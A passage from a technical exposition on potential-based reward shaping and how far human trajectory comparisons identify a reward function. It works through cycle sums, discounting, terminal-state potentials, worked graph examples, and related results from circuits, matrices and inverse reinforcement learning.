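A small graph shows how this can leave more freedom than shaping accounts for. States P and Q each have a self-loop, with rewards 1 and 3, and two parallel arcs lead from P to Q, with rewards 10 and 0. No arc leads back. The only simple cycles are the self-loops, so the cycle sums do not constrain the rewards of the parallel arcs. Shaping can raise or lower these two rewards together, by changing Φ(Q) − Φ(P), but cannot change the gap of 10 between them. Swapping the two rewards would change which arc has the higher reward but leave every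 long-run average the same. This graph therefore has one dimension of freedom beyond shaping.

The surplus is easy to count in general. Suppose a connected graph has k strongly connected components and b arcs between them. Inside a component with $n_i$ states, the cycle theorem leaves $n_i - 1$ dimensions free. Over all components these add up to n − k. The b arcs between components are completely free, so the total freedom is n − k + b. Shaping accounts for n − 1 of these dimensions, which leaves

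$$(n-k+b)-(n-1)=b-k+1.$$

Shrinking each component to a single point and keeping the arcs between components gives a connected graph with k points and b arcs. The surplus, b − k + 1, is the number of independent loops in this graph when the directions of the arcs are ignored.

| Graph | n | m | k | b | Total freedom | Shaping | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state example | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
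| P and Q, two joining arcs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q, one joining arc | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Parab and colleagues use the diamond as a counterexample to show that the theorem needs its connectivity condition. Two paths lead from u to w, one through x and the other through y. The graph has no cycles, so any two rewards on it trivially have equal cycle sums. But no potential produces the change that adds 1 to both arcs through x and subtracts 1 from both arcs through y. If Φ(u) = 0, Φ(w) would have to be 2 by the first path and −2 by the second.

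With a single arc from P to Q, the surplus vanishes even though the graph is still not strongly connected. Strong connectivity is therefore not necessary for cycle sums to leave only shaping undetermined, though it is sufficient. The exact condition, given by Gleiss and colleagues, is that single arcs link the strongly connected components in the pattern of a tree.

The surplus can be zero even when the data provide little information about the reward. In a tree, such as the graph of all texts that a language model could generate from one prompt, every state is its own component and m = n − 1. There are no cycle sums to observe, and only shaping remains undetermined, but shaping can turn any reward into any other. Saunders and Schneider (1978) prove the equivalent statement for matrices in *Flows on Graphs Applied to Diagonal Similarity and Diagonal Equivalence for Matrices*. If the potential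 must be zero in terminal states, however, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(root), to the total along every path from the root to a leaf, so it cannot change the differences between these totals.

If the outsider learns only differences between long-run averages, the per-step constant adds one dimension to the total freedom when the graph has a cycle, and the surplus doesn't change. In the graph with two joining arcs, the outsider learns only that Q's loop earns 2 more per step than P's. The three remaining dimensions are shaping, the per-step constant and the gap between the parallel arcs. If the outsider never compares cycles in different components, each component that contains a cycle has its own constant.

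### Older forms of the theorem

The oldest result related to the cycle theorem is Kirchhoff's loop law for electrical circuits, now usually called the voltage law. *On the Solution of the Equations...* (Kirchhoff, 1847) considers wires that meet at junctions. Each wire has a resistance w, a current I and an electromotive force E, such as that of a battery. Round any closed loop, the products wI add up to the same total as the forces E, so E − wI sums to zero, just as D sums to zero round every cycle. The potential here is the electric potential of each junction, and E − wI is the rise in potential along a wire.

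The 1847 paper takes the loop law as given and proves how many independent equations it provides. In the notation used for transition graphs, a connected circuit with m wires and n junctions has m − n + 1 of them (Kirchhoff used m and n the other way round). The proof removes wires until no loop is left, then restores each removed wire on its own. Each restored wire closes exactly one loop, and the equation for that loop contains a current that appears in none of the others. The wires that were never removed form a spanning tree, so the proof divides the arcs in the same way as the test for shaping. The law that currents balance at each junction adds n − 1 independent equations, for a total of m, which is enough to determine all m currents.

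An agent in a decision process can follow an arc only forwards. Kirchhoff's loops can traverse a wire in either direction because current can flow both ways, so a circuit only has to be connected.

Engel and Schneider (1973), in *Cyclic and Diagonal Products on a Matrix*, prove a version that respects direction. A square matrix defines a graph with an arc from i to j wherever the entry in row i and column j is not zero, and the matrix is irreducible if this graph is strongly connected. A cyclic product is the product of the entries round a simple cycle. Engel and Schneider show that if A is irreducible and B has the same cyclic products, then there are nonzero numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with

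$$a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\frac{x_j}{x_i}.$$

The numbers x_i are unique up to a common factor. If all the nonzero entries are positive, the x_i can be chosen positive, and taking logarithms gives log a_ij − log b_ij = log x_j − log x_i. For graphs without parallel arcs, this is the cycle theorem with log x as the potential. The restriction is needed because a matrix has only one entry for each ordered pair of states.

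The three-state example illustrates the translation. Raising 2 to the power of each reward turns the rewards 1, 2, 4 and 0 into 2, 4, 16 and 1, and the cycle sums 3 and 6 into cyclic products of 8 and 64. The potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1, Φ(C) = −2 becomes the factors 1, 2 and 1/4. Rescaling with these factors gives the entries 4, 2, 4 and 8 and leaves the cyclic products unchanged. The base-2 logarithms of the new entries are the shaped rewards 2, 1, 2 and 3.

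Engel and Schneider also prove that, conversely, if A is not irreducible, some matrix B has the same cyclic products but is not a rescaling of A. This is consistent with the case of P and Q with one joining arc, because B may have zeros in different places, and therefore a different graph. For P and Q, deleting the joining arc gives such a B, since the cyclic products stay the same but no rescaling can remove an arc. Someone who already knows the transition graph can rule out such a B, so the condition for shaping to be the only freedom is then the weaker one that Gleiss and colleagues found.

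Parab and colleagues work with complex numbers of absolute value 1, so multiplying them adds their angles. If each arc carries the number $e^{iD}$, their results show that every cyclic product is 1 exactly when the resulting matrix has the same eigenvalues as the matrix with a 1 for each arc. This tests the cycle sums without using a potential, but it cannot distinguish a sum of 2π from a sum of zero, and the diamond passes the test even though no potential exists.

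Dynamical systems theory has a version of this result for rewards that depend on an agent's entire past and future. Livshits (1972), in *Cohomology of dynamical systems*, gives criteria for writing a function f as g(Tx) − g(x), where T moves the system forward one step. These systems include topological Markov chains, whose points are walks on a finite graph that extend infinitely in both directions. Pollicott and Sharp (2025), in *Transitivity and an abelian Livšic theorem for covers*, state the classical result that, on a strongly connected graph, f has this form if it sums to zero over one period of every periodic walk and the influence of distant steps on f fades fast enough. The function g corresponds to the potential, but it may also depend on the whole walk.

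The proof follows the one for finite graphs, but it defines g by summing f along a single infinite walk that comes arbitrarily close to every other walk, instead of along paths from a root. Whenever this walk nearly returns to an earlier point, closing the gap gives a periodic walk, over which f sums to zero. The values of g at the two nearby points must therefore be close, so g extends continuously to all walks.

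Pollicott and Sharp then ask what happens when f is known to sum to zero only over some of the periodic walks. A special case of their answer can be described in terms of fuel. Suppose that every visit to a state adds or uses a whole number of units of fuel, and that the agent can get from any state and fuel level to any other. If an outsider can compare rewards only on cycles that use no fuel overall, the undetected changes are shaping plus a fixed amount of reward per unit of fuel. The fuel term adds one dimension to the set of undetected changes because it sums to zero on exactly the cycles that the outsider sees.

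Saunders and Schneider do not need strong connectivity because they allow loops to follow arcs backwards, as in Kirchhoff's circuits, and subtract the rewards on those arcs. If two rewards agree on every such loop, they differ by shaping, whatever the directions of the arcs. When two arcs join P to Q, the extra loop goes out along one and back along the other, and its sum is 10 − 0 = 10. No agent could follow this loop, but 10 is also the difference in return between two trajectories from P to Q. Comparing trajectories with the same start and end can therefore supply the information that directed cycles leave out.

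## Trajectories that share a start state and an end state

Suppose a person compares only trajectories of any length that start at a state s and end at another state t, without discounting. If every arc of the transition graph lies on some trajectory from s to t, the differences between the trajectories' returns determine the reward up to potential shaping.

Shaping is invisible here because it adds the same amount, Φ(t) − Φ(s), to every return. For the converse, let r and r′ be two rewards with the same return differences, and let D = r′ − r on each arc. Then D has the same total, c, along every trajectory from s to t. As in the proof of the cycle theorem, let Φ(x) be the sum of D along a path from s to x. It only remains to check that every path gives the same sum. If P and P′ are two paths from s to x, some path Q continues from x to t, because x lies on a trajectory from s to t. Hence

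$$D(P)+D(Q)=c=D(P')+D(Q),$$

so D(P) = D(P′), and D is shaping with potential Φ.

The proof of the cycle theorem needed a path back to the root, but here Q only has to reach t. In a strongly connected graph, every arc lies on some trajectory from s to t, for any choice of s and t. Strong connectivity is therefore sufficient for this theorem, but the diamond shows that it isn't necessary.

The diamond's two middle states are u and v, so its only trajectories from s to t are s-u-t and s-v-t. The table gives two rewards on this graph.

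| Arc | Original reward | Alternative reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to u | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| u to t | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| s to v | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v to t | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The original returns are 4 and 2, and the alternative returns are 2 and 0, so the difference is 2 in both cases. The change is shaping with Φ(s) = 0, Φ(u) = −1, Φ(v) = 0 and Φ(t) = −2. There is one comparison vector, (1, 1, −1, −1), so the remaining freedom has dimension 4 − 1 = 3, which equals the n − 1 dimensions of shaping. Cycle sums left all four dimensions free, so they could not rule out adding 1 to both arcs through u and subtracting 1 from both arcs through v. That change would raise the difference between the returns from 2 to 6.

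An arc that lies on no trajectory from s to t is never part of a comparison, so its reward can be anything. This freedom doesn't always go beyond shaping. If a single arc leads from u to a dead end w, shaping can produce any change to its reward through the choice of Φ(w). Two parallel arcs from u to w would add one dimension beyond shaping, as the two arcs from P to Q did for cycle sums.

### Closing the graph with a return arc

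The theorem also follows from the cycle theorem if we add an arc from t back to s. Every state can be reached from s and can reach t, so the new arc makes the graph strongly connected. We set D to −c on this arc, so that adding it to any trajectory from s to t gives a cycle with total change c − c = 0. A cycle that avoids the new arc also has total change 0, because a trajectory from s to t can include it as a detour, and the total is c with or without the detour. D therefore sums to zero around every cycle, so by the cycle theorem it comes from a potential.

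Knowing the returns themselves, rather than only their differences, would give an outsider one more independent cycle sum. The enlarged graph has m + 1 arcs and therefore m − n + 2 independent cycle sums. An outsider who knows the returns can get all of these sums by setting the reward of the return arc to zero. An outsider who knows only the differences does not know c, so one sum is missing. If s and t are different states, the remaining freedom is therefore n − 2 in the first case and n − 1 in the second. In the diamond, knowing that the returns are 4 and 2 would rule out the alternative reward in the table, because shaping would then require Φ(s) = Φ(t).

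### Diamonds as a local test

Jenner and colleagues define a diamond as a pair of two-step trajectories that share a start state and an end state. They call a graph diamond-complete if any two arcs that leave the same state can each be extended by one step to meet again. They prove that, when γ is below 1 and every state has at least one outgoing arc, a change to the reward on such a graph is shaping if it leaves the comparison within every diamond unchanged.

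A short argument for finite graphs shows why. Let V(x) be the highest discounted total of D that any infinite trajectory from x can collect. Shaping D with V as the potential gives a new change that is never positive and is zero on at least one arc out of every state. Suppose its lowest value is −a. Take the arc with this value and an arc with value zero from the same state, and complete them to a diamond. Since the diamond's two sides have equal totals,

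$$-a+\gamma p = 0+\gamma q,$$

where p and q are the values on the closing arcs and lie between −a and 0. Therefore a = γ(p − q) ≤ γa, which is possible only if a = 0. The shaped change is zero everywhere, so D itself was shaping.

The argument fails without discounting. Suppose six states form a ring and the agent can step either way. Let D be 1 on every clockwise arc and −1 on every anticlockwise arc. The two arcs from any state form a diamond, because the agent can take either one and then step back. At γ = 1, both sides of each diamond total zero, but a full clockwise circuit totals 6, so D is not shaping. When γ is below 1, the two sides total 1 − γ and γ − 1, so comparing them detects the change.

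### Different starts

Shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories' returns if they start in different states, because it subtracts the potential of each start state. For example, two trajectories that start in different states and end in the same state might have undiscounted returns of 5 and 4. If the potential is 3 at the first start state and 0 at both the second start state and the end state, shaping changes the returns to 2 and 4.

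Shaping preserves comparisons between trajectories from different starts if the potential has the same value k at every start. Skalse and colleagues call this "k-initial" shaping. If all trajectories end at t and there is no discounting, these comparisons detect every other change. To prove this, we can add a new state with an arc of known reward zero to each start. All trajectories now share a start, so any undetected change must be shaping. Shaping cannot alter the known zeros, so the potential at every start must equal the potential at the new state. With p starts, the remaining freedom falls from n − 1 dimensions to n − p.

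If the person compares only trajectories with the same start, the comparisons don't determine the potentials of the start states. An outsider could learn a reward that gets every observed comparison right but gives returns of 2 and 4 to two trajectories with different starts, where the person's returns are 5 and 4. The learned reward would be reliable for choosing what to do from a given start, but not for choosing between starts.

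*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) covers random start states. It compares probability distributions over infinite trajectories by expected return, with γ below 1. Shaping lowers the expected return by the average potential of the start state, which depends only on the start distribution. Shaping therefore preserves the preference between two trajectory distributions for every potential if and only if their start distributions agree (Theorem 4.4).

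When the start distributions differ, some potential reverses the preference, but many others do not, so the qualifier "for every possible potential" is necessary. Suppose one distribution starts at X or Y with equal probability and the other always starts at Z. The potential Φ(X) = 3, Φ(Y) = −3 and Φ(Z) = 0 averages zero under both distributions, so it changes neither expected return. The preference can also survive a potential with unequal averages. If the expected returns are 5 and 4, the first remains higher unless the average potential under its start distribution exceeds the second's by at least 1.

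To build a potential that does reverse the order, let μ₁(x) and μ₂(x) be the probabilities of starting at x under the two distributions, and set Φ(x) = b(μ₁(x) − μ₂(x)). The average potential under the first distribution then exceeds the average under the second by

$$b\sum_x\bigl(\mu_1(x)-\mu_2(x)\bigr)^2.$$

This is positive whenever the start distributions differ and b > 0, so a large enough b outweighs any advantage the first distribution had.

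Muslimani and colleagues need this result for their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They prove that the coefficient stays the same under every shaping if and only if the two sides of each comparison share a start distribution, which may differ between comparisons. If the person also prefers the first trajectory in the example with returns of 5 and 4, shaping would lower a coefficient based on that one comparison from 1 to −1.

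In one study, the coefficient helped 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. But the study's episodes stop after 200 steps, whereas the theorem assumes they never end. At γ = 0.99, for example, the potential of the final state would still have a weight of about 0.13 in the return, so shaping could still change comparisons between trajectories that share a start state.

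### Different ends

Without discounting, as with start states, an undetected potential must have the same value at every end state that the person compares. We can show this by adding a final state and giving each end state an arc to it with a known reward of zero.

With discounting, giving every end state the same potential is no longer enough, because the end term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ also depends on the trajectory's length. Setting the potential to zero at every end state removes this term.

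This condition gives a discounted version of the theorem. Suppose all trajectories start at s, end in one of several states, and together use every arc. Suppose also that D has the same discounted total along each trajectory. Then the argument for Boltzmann comparisons of infinite trajectories also applies here, with Φ(x) equal to minus the discounted total of D from x to an end state. This total is zero at an end state, so the undetected changes are exactly the shapings with zero potential at the end states.

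*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a nonzero potential at a terminal state can mislead a learner. From one state, the agent can move to goal g₁ for a reward of 0 or to goal g₂ for a reward of 100, and the episode then ends. The potential is 1000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 at the state before them. Shaping changes the rewards to 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the agent prefers the wrong goal, g₁, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

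An earlier proposal by Grześ was to pay no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem back by one state. The sum now telescopes to

$$\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})-\Phi(s_0),$$

so the potential of the state before the goal can distort the choice instead. The 2017 paper therefore sets the potential of the final state to zero and still pays the last shaping reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: each step takes back the potential that the previous step added, but after the last step there is no further step to do so.

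Ng and colleagues did not settle this point. According to Grześ, they left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, which is reasonable because the agent takes no action there. But the goal's potential is also used to calculate the shaping reward for the step that reaches the goal.

Zero is a convenient choice of terminal potential, though not always the only one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the more general requirement that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and gives zero potential in terminal states as a standard way to ensure this. Without discounting, a potential of 7 in every terminal state would work equally well.

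Someone inferring a reward either derives the convention from a person's comparisons or assumes it, depending on which trajectories the person compares. Comparisons between trajectories that end at g₁ and trajectories that end at g₂ show how the two goals differ in value. If the person only compares trajectories with the same end state, the comparisons don't contain this information, and setting both potentials to zero means assuming that the inferred reward already values the two goals correctly.

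*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses shaping to make learned rewards easier to read. The method searches for the potential that makes a reward as sparse or as smooth as possible, and it requires zero potential in terminal states when the horizon is finite. On a 10-by-10 grid, it turned a reward obscured by shaping back into something close to the original, which was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. Without the restriction on terminal states, a simplified reward could rank the possible endings differently from the original reward.

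### A method with nonzero end potentials

Some methods deliberately break the convention that potentials are zero at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. With zero end potentials, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper leaves the end potentials nonzero to try to speed up learning, but this gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

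*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train language-model agents to do household tasks in a text simulator, shop on a simulated website, solve box-pushing puzzles and answer questions with a search engine. In these tasks, an agent normally learns only at the end whether it succeeded. RewardFlow samples several trajectories for the same task, merges matching states and joins the observed steps into a directed graph. A state that is d steps from the nearest observed success gets a potential of $0.9^d$, so a success state gets 1. A state with no observed path to success gets 0. The reward for each action is the potential of the state it reaches minus that of the state it leaves.

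The factor of 0.9 determines the potentials but does not discount the rewards, so if the graph retains every step, the rewards sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). An episode can end when the agent succeeds, fails, or runs out of turns. The limit is 25 turns for household tasks, 15 for shopping and puzzles, and 4 for search. An agent that runs out of turns may stop in a state that has a positive potential because another trajectory succeeded from it.

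A small case adapted from the paper shows the effect. One trajectory goes from K to M and fails at F. Another goes from K through L to M and succeeds at S. The potentials are 1 at S, 0.9 at M, 0.81 at both L and K, and 0 at F. Suppose a third trajectory runs out of turns at M.

| Trajectory | Outcome | End potential | Total action reward | Total with end potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
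| K-L-M-S | success | 1 | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| K-M | out of turns | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| K-M-F | failure | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

With zero end potentials, the totals would not distinguish success from failure. With RewardFlow's potentials, success has the highest total. Feng and colleagues prove that this holds for trajectories from the same start if the graph retains all their steps and does not merge the failed end with a success state. But the two unsuccessful trajectories also get different totals, although they are equally bad if only success counts. Adding these action rewards to the outcome reward would therefore change the ranking, so the usual guarantee for shaping does not apply.

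RewardFlow compares each action's reward with the average reward of the actions taken from the same state, rather than training on the totals directly. Because these actions start from the same state, that state's potential cancels, and the comparison depends only on the potentials of the states they reach. At K, moving to M earns 0.09 and moving to L earns 0, so the method favours M even though the trajectory that took this shortcut failed.

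The method also keeps a separate training signal for the outcome of the whole episode. In the household tasks, an agent with 3 billion parameters succeeded 59.4% of the time when trained on outcomes alone, 7.0% when trained on the graph rewards (the potential differences) alone and 75.5% when trained on both. The graph rewards therefore helped when added to the original reward but were a poor substitute for it.

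### Rewards that depend on time

So far, each arc has had the same reward whenever the agent uses it. If the reward can also depend on the time step, we can unroll the graph into layers. Layer $j$ has a vertex for each state the agent can be in at time $j$. Every arc leads from one layer to the next, so there are no cycles, and all trajectories from the start to a given vertex have the same length. With discounting, every arc that leaves layer $j$ has the same weight, $\gamma^j$, so we can multiply the rewards by these weights and use the undiscounted theorem.

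If the trajectories share a start and an end and together use every arc of the unrolled graph, only shaping remains undetermined. The potential can now depend on both state and time, so shaping adds

$$\gamma\Phi(y,j+1)-\Phi(x,j)$$

to an arc from x to y at time j. Jenner and colleagues credit this form to Devlin and Kudenko (2012) and derive it from an analogy with classical mechanics. A system's motion follows from a function called the Lagrangian, and adding the time derivative of any function of position and time to the Lagrangian leaves the motion unchanged.

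In the three-state example, the two walks of length 5 from A back to A, A-B-A-C-B-A and A-C-B-A-B-A, tie without discounting if the reward does not depend on time. In the unrolled graph, they separate at the first step and meet again at B at time 4. Together they use 9 vertices and 9 arcs, which form a diamond with longer sides and a shared last step. If the reward can depend on time, comparing the walks reveals one number, which shows whether the person would rather take the short loop first or last. The other 8 dimensions of the reward on these arcs are shaping.

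When an episode can stop in a state that other episodes pass through, Grześ sets that state's potential to zero only in the trajectories that stop there. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the result as a time-dependent potential, because the usual potential applies at every step except the last. In the unrolled graph, the state where an episode stops and the same state in the middle of an episode are different vertices. But the shaped reward then depends on time even if the original reward did not. For example, if γ = 1, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and the original reward on the arc from A to B is 1, the shaped reward is 2 in the middle of an episode and 1 on the last step.

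The freedom is much smaller if the person can combine outcomes from different periods in any way. Suppose someone chooses one of several meals each day for T days, no choice restricts a later one, and the total value is the sum of the daily values. An outsider can find the difference in value between two meals on a given day by comparing two plans that differ only on that day. These comparisons determine everything except per-period constants, one number per day added to the value of every meal that day.

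These constants are also a form of shaping. If today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, the unrolled graph needs only one vertex per layer, with a parallel arc for each meal. It has T + 1 vertices, so shaping has T dimensions, one for each day.

When the available actions depend on earlier choices, the layers contain more vertices and the outsider learns less. In the diamond, only the arc from u to t can follow the arc from s to u, and only the arc from v to t can follow the arc from s to v. If the agent could combine either first step with either second step, only the two per-period constants would be undetermined. Since it cannot, the outsider also cannot detect a change that raises the reward from s to u by 1 and lowers the reward from u to t by 1, so three dimensions are undetermined in total. In general, each layer with q vertices adds q − 1 dimensions to the per-period constants.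 In the five-step walks from A to A, the agent can be in either of two states at each of times 1, 2 and 3, which adds three dimensions to the five per-period constants.

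## Infinite trajectories with discounting

Suppose that γ is below 1, that every state has at least one outgoing arc, so a trajectory can always continue, and that a person compares infinite trajectories from one start state. If the agent can reach every state from the start, the return differences determine the reward up to potential shaping, even though infinite trajectories have no end state to share. This condition on the graph is weaker than the previous one because the agent need not be able to return to the start or to reach any particular end state.

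Shaping does not affect these comparisons because the end term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, vanishes as $T \to \infty$, so every return from $s_0$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. On a finite graph, $\Phi$ takes finitely many values, so the end term is at most $\gamma^T \max_s |\Phi(s)|$ in absolute value. If $\max_s |\Phi(s)| = 16$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, this bound is below 0.02 after ten steps.

Shaping can change the ranking of trajectories on an infinite graph. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and at each position s either steps to s + 1 or leaves for a terminal state. Let γ = 1/2, and let the potential be $2^s$ at position s and 0 in the terminal state. Shaping then adds nothing to a step forward and $-2^s$ to leaving from s. The agent leaves from s at time s, so this term has weight $2^{-s}$ and every trajectory that leaves loses 1. The trajectory that walks forever loses nothing,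 so shaping can move it ahead of the others. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works with bounded rewards and potentials, which rules this out.

### From a constant difference to a potential

Skalse and colleagues prove in their Lemma B.3 that these comparisons detect every other change. Let r and r′ be two rewards with returns G and G′, and suppose that G′ = G − k for the same constant k on every infinite trajectory from the start.

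Take any state s that the agent can reach. Let ζ be a route of T steps from the start to s, and let ξ be an infinite continuation from s. The return of the whole trajectory is $G(\zeta)+\gamma^T G(\xi)$, and the same formula holds for G′. Subtracting the two returns and solving for the difference on the continuation gives

$$G(\xi)-G'(\xi)=\frac{k-G(\zeta)+G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^T}.$$

The left side depends only on the continuation and the right side only on the route. Since the two sides are equal, their common value depends on neither the continuation nor the route, only on s. This value is the potential Φ(s). At the start we can use a route of zero steps, which gives Φ = k.

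Splitting off the first reward of a continuation then gives r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every reachable arc, as in the argument for Boltzmann comparisons.

The earlier proofs required a path back to the root or onwards to t. Here any continuation works, and every state has one, so reachability is enough.

The three-state example shows how routes of different lengths agree. Let γ = 1/2 and let r′ be 13/6 on the arc from A to C and zero on the other three arcs. On every infinite trajectory from A, the return under r′ is 8/3 lower than under the original reward, so k = 8/3. The route A-B has returns of 1 and 0, which gives

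$$\Phi(B)=\frac{8/3-1+0}{1/2}=\frac{10}{3}.$$

The route A-C-B has returns of 4 and 13/6 and takes two steps, so it gives (8/3 − 4 + 13/6)/(1/4), which is also 10/3.

If the person reports the returns themselves, k and the potential at the start are both zero, which gives Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and colleagues.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the lemma for all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. The paper notes that the same result holds for possible trajectories, except that the reward on unreachable transitions is arbitrary. It also shows that all returns from the start are multiplied by a positive factor c exactly when the reward is multiplied by c and shaped with a potential that is zero at the start. Together, these results show that shaping and positive scaling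 of the reward correspond exactly to multiplying the returns by a positive factor and adding a constant.

Economists found much the same ambiguity in choice data. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that if two utility functions produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor, they differ only by shaping.

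### Arcs that the agent cannot reach

The graph of P and Q shows what discounting adds when the graph is not strongly connected. Its self-loops have rewards of 1 and 3, and its parallel arcs from P to Q have rewards of 10 and 0. Cycle sums left one dimension of freedom beyond shaping in this graph.

Now suppose a person compares infinite trajectories from P at γ = 1/2. Staying at P forever returns 2. Crossing immediately and staying at Q returns 13 by one arc and 3 by the other. Shaping with Φ(P) = 2 and Φ(Q) = 6 reduces both self-loops to zero and leaves 11 and 1 on the parallel arcs, the gains from crossing immediately instead of staying. These gains are fixed, so the reward has no freedom beyond shaping. The agent can cross only once, but under discounting that step still affects the return.

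If the agent starts at Q instead, it has only one trajectory, so the person has nothing to compare. All four rewards are then unconstrained, although shaping accounts for only two of the four dimensions.

Skalse and colleagues call an arbitrary change to unreachable arcs a "mask". In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for demonstrations in general state spaces, the reward may similarly change on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

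Some of these arbitrary changes are themselves shaping. An unreachable state with a single outgoing arc has a potential of its own, and choosing that potential can produce any change to the arc's reward. Further arcs out of the same state add freedom that shaping cannot explain. The freedom beyond shaping therefore has dimension

$$(\text{unreachable arcs})-(\text{unreachable states}).$$

When the start state is Q, this quantity is 3 − 1 = 2. It is zero exactly when every unreachable state has only one outgoing arc, so it is sufficient, but not necessary, that every state be reachable.

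Reachability also doesn't determine how easily a person's comparisons reveal a reward. An arc that the agent first reaches after T steps affects the return with weight at most $\gamma^T$, and the proof divides by $\gamma^T$ to recover the potential. At γ = 0.9, an error in a return difference could become about 194 times larger in the potential of a state 50 steps away. Skalse and colleagues state their results for unlimited data and leave the effect of sample size to future work.

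### Discounted loop sums

Without discounting, the sum around a cycle is the same from every starting state, and shaping cannot change it. Neither holds when γ is below 1. At γ = 1/2, the loop through A, C and B returns 4.5 from A, 4 from B and 2 from C. Once round a loop of length L from state s, shaping adds

$$\gamma^L\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=(\gamma^L-1)\Phi(s).$$

The leftover terms no longer cancel because the agent gives up Φ(s) at full weight and gets it back at weight $\gamma^L$.

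The amount shaping adds to a loop's return also depends on the loop's length, so shaping can reverse the ranking of two loops from the same state. From A, the short loop has a return of 2 and the long loop has a return of 4.5. With Φ(A) = 40, shaping subtracts 30 from the short loop's return and 35 from the long loop's, so the returns become −28 and −30.5.

This reversal doesn't affect infinite trajectories. Repeating a loop forever multiplies its return by $1/(1-\gamma^L)$, because each round has $\gamma^L$ times the weight of the previous one. Under the original reward, the short loop repeated forever returns 8/3 and the long loop 36/7, or about 5.1. Shaping with Φ(A) = 40 lowers both returns by exactly 40, so the long loop still has the higher return. The useful quantity for loops through the same state is therefore the difference between their returns when repeated forever.

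If the graph is a single cycle, shaping can turn the zero reward into any other reward. Deleting the arc from A to B leaves the cycle A-C-B-A with rewards 4, 0 and 2. At γ = 1/2, shaping with Φ(A) = 36/7, Φ(C) = 16/7 and Φ(B) = 32/7 makes all three rewards zero. Each potential is the discounted return from following the cycle forever, starting in that state.

At γ = 1, no potential can remove the rewards, because they sum to 6 around the cycle. As γ approaches 1, the potentials needed to remove them grow without limit, and are already about 200 at γ = 0.99. The single cycle also gives the agent no choices, so a person who compares infinite trajectories from one start has only one trajectory and learns nothing about the reward.

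### How many numbers the comparisons fix

With γ below 1, shaping has n dimensions, one more than without discounting, because only the zero potential leaves every reward unchanged. If shaping with Φ changes no reward, then Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) on every arc, and following the arcs for T steps gives $\Phi(s)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. The right side tends to zero as T grows, so Φ is zero everywhere.

The additional dimension is the per-step constant, which is a form of shaping only when γ is below 1. Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as a discounted gradient on a graph, which is nonzero for a constant potential even though the ordinary gradient is zero. In the three-state example, subtracting 4 from every arc reversed the order of the undiscounted cycle sums. At γ = 1/2, the same subtraction lowers every infinite return by 8, so it preserves every comparison.

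If the agent can reach every state, the comparisons therefore fix m − n numbers. The comparison vectors lead to the same count. For any infinite trajectory, add up the discounted counts of the arcs into a state and of the arcs out of it. The agent leaves one step after it arrives, so the count out is γ times the count in, plus 1 if the trajectory starts there. Subtracting two trajectories from the same start removes the 1. Every comparison vector thus satisfies

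$$\text{count out}=\gamma\times\text{count in}$$

at each of the n states, which leaves at most m − n independent vectors.

In an undiscounted closed walk, the number of departures from each state equals the number of arrivals. This gives n equations, one per state, but only n − 1 are independent: each arc leaves one state and enters one state, so the equations sum to an identity. Discounting by γ removes this redundancy, so all n equations are independent.

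Skalse and Abate reach the same number from the behaviour of policies. They show that if each state has the same number of actions, the discounted visit counts of all policies span an affine space with

$$(\text{states})\times(\text{actions per state}-1)$$

dimensions. The number of arcs is the number of states times the actions per state, so this is m − n.

The table compares the counts for a strongly connected graph.

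| What the outsider knows | Remaining freedom | Numbers fixed | Numbers fixed in the three-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted cycle sums | n − 1 | m − n + 1 | 2 |
| Differences between long-run averages | n | m − n | 1 |
| Differences between discounted returns from one start | n | m − n | 1 |
| Discounted returns from one start | n − 1 | m − n + 1 | 2 |

Discounted comparisons and differences between long-run averages determine equally many numbers on such a graph because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes neither. On the graph of P and Q, however, discounted comparisons from P determine two numbers, while differences between long-run averages determine only one.

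Terminal states reduce the freedom further, because the potential must be zero in each of them. If all q terminal states are reachable, the freedom falls from n to n − q dimensions.

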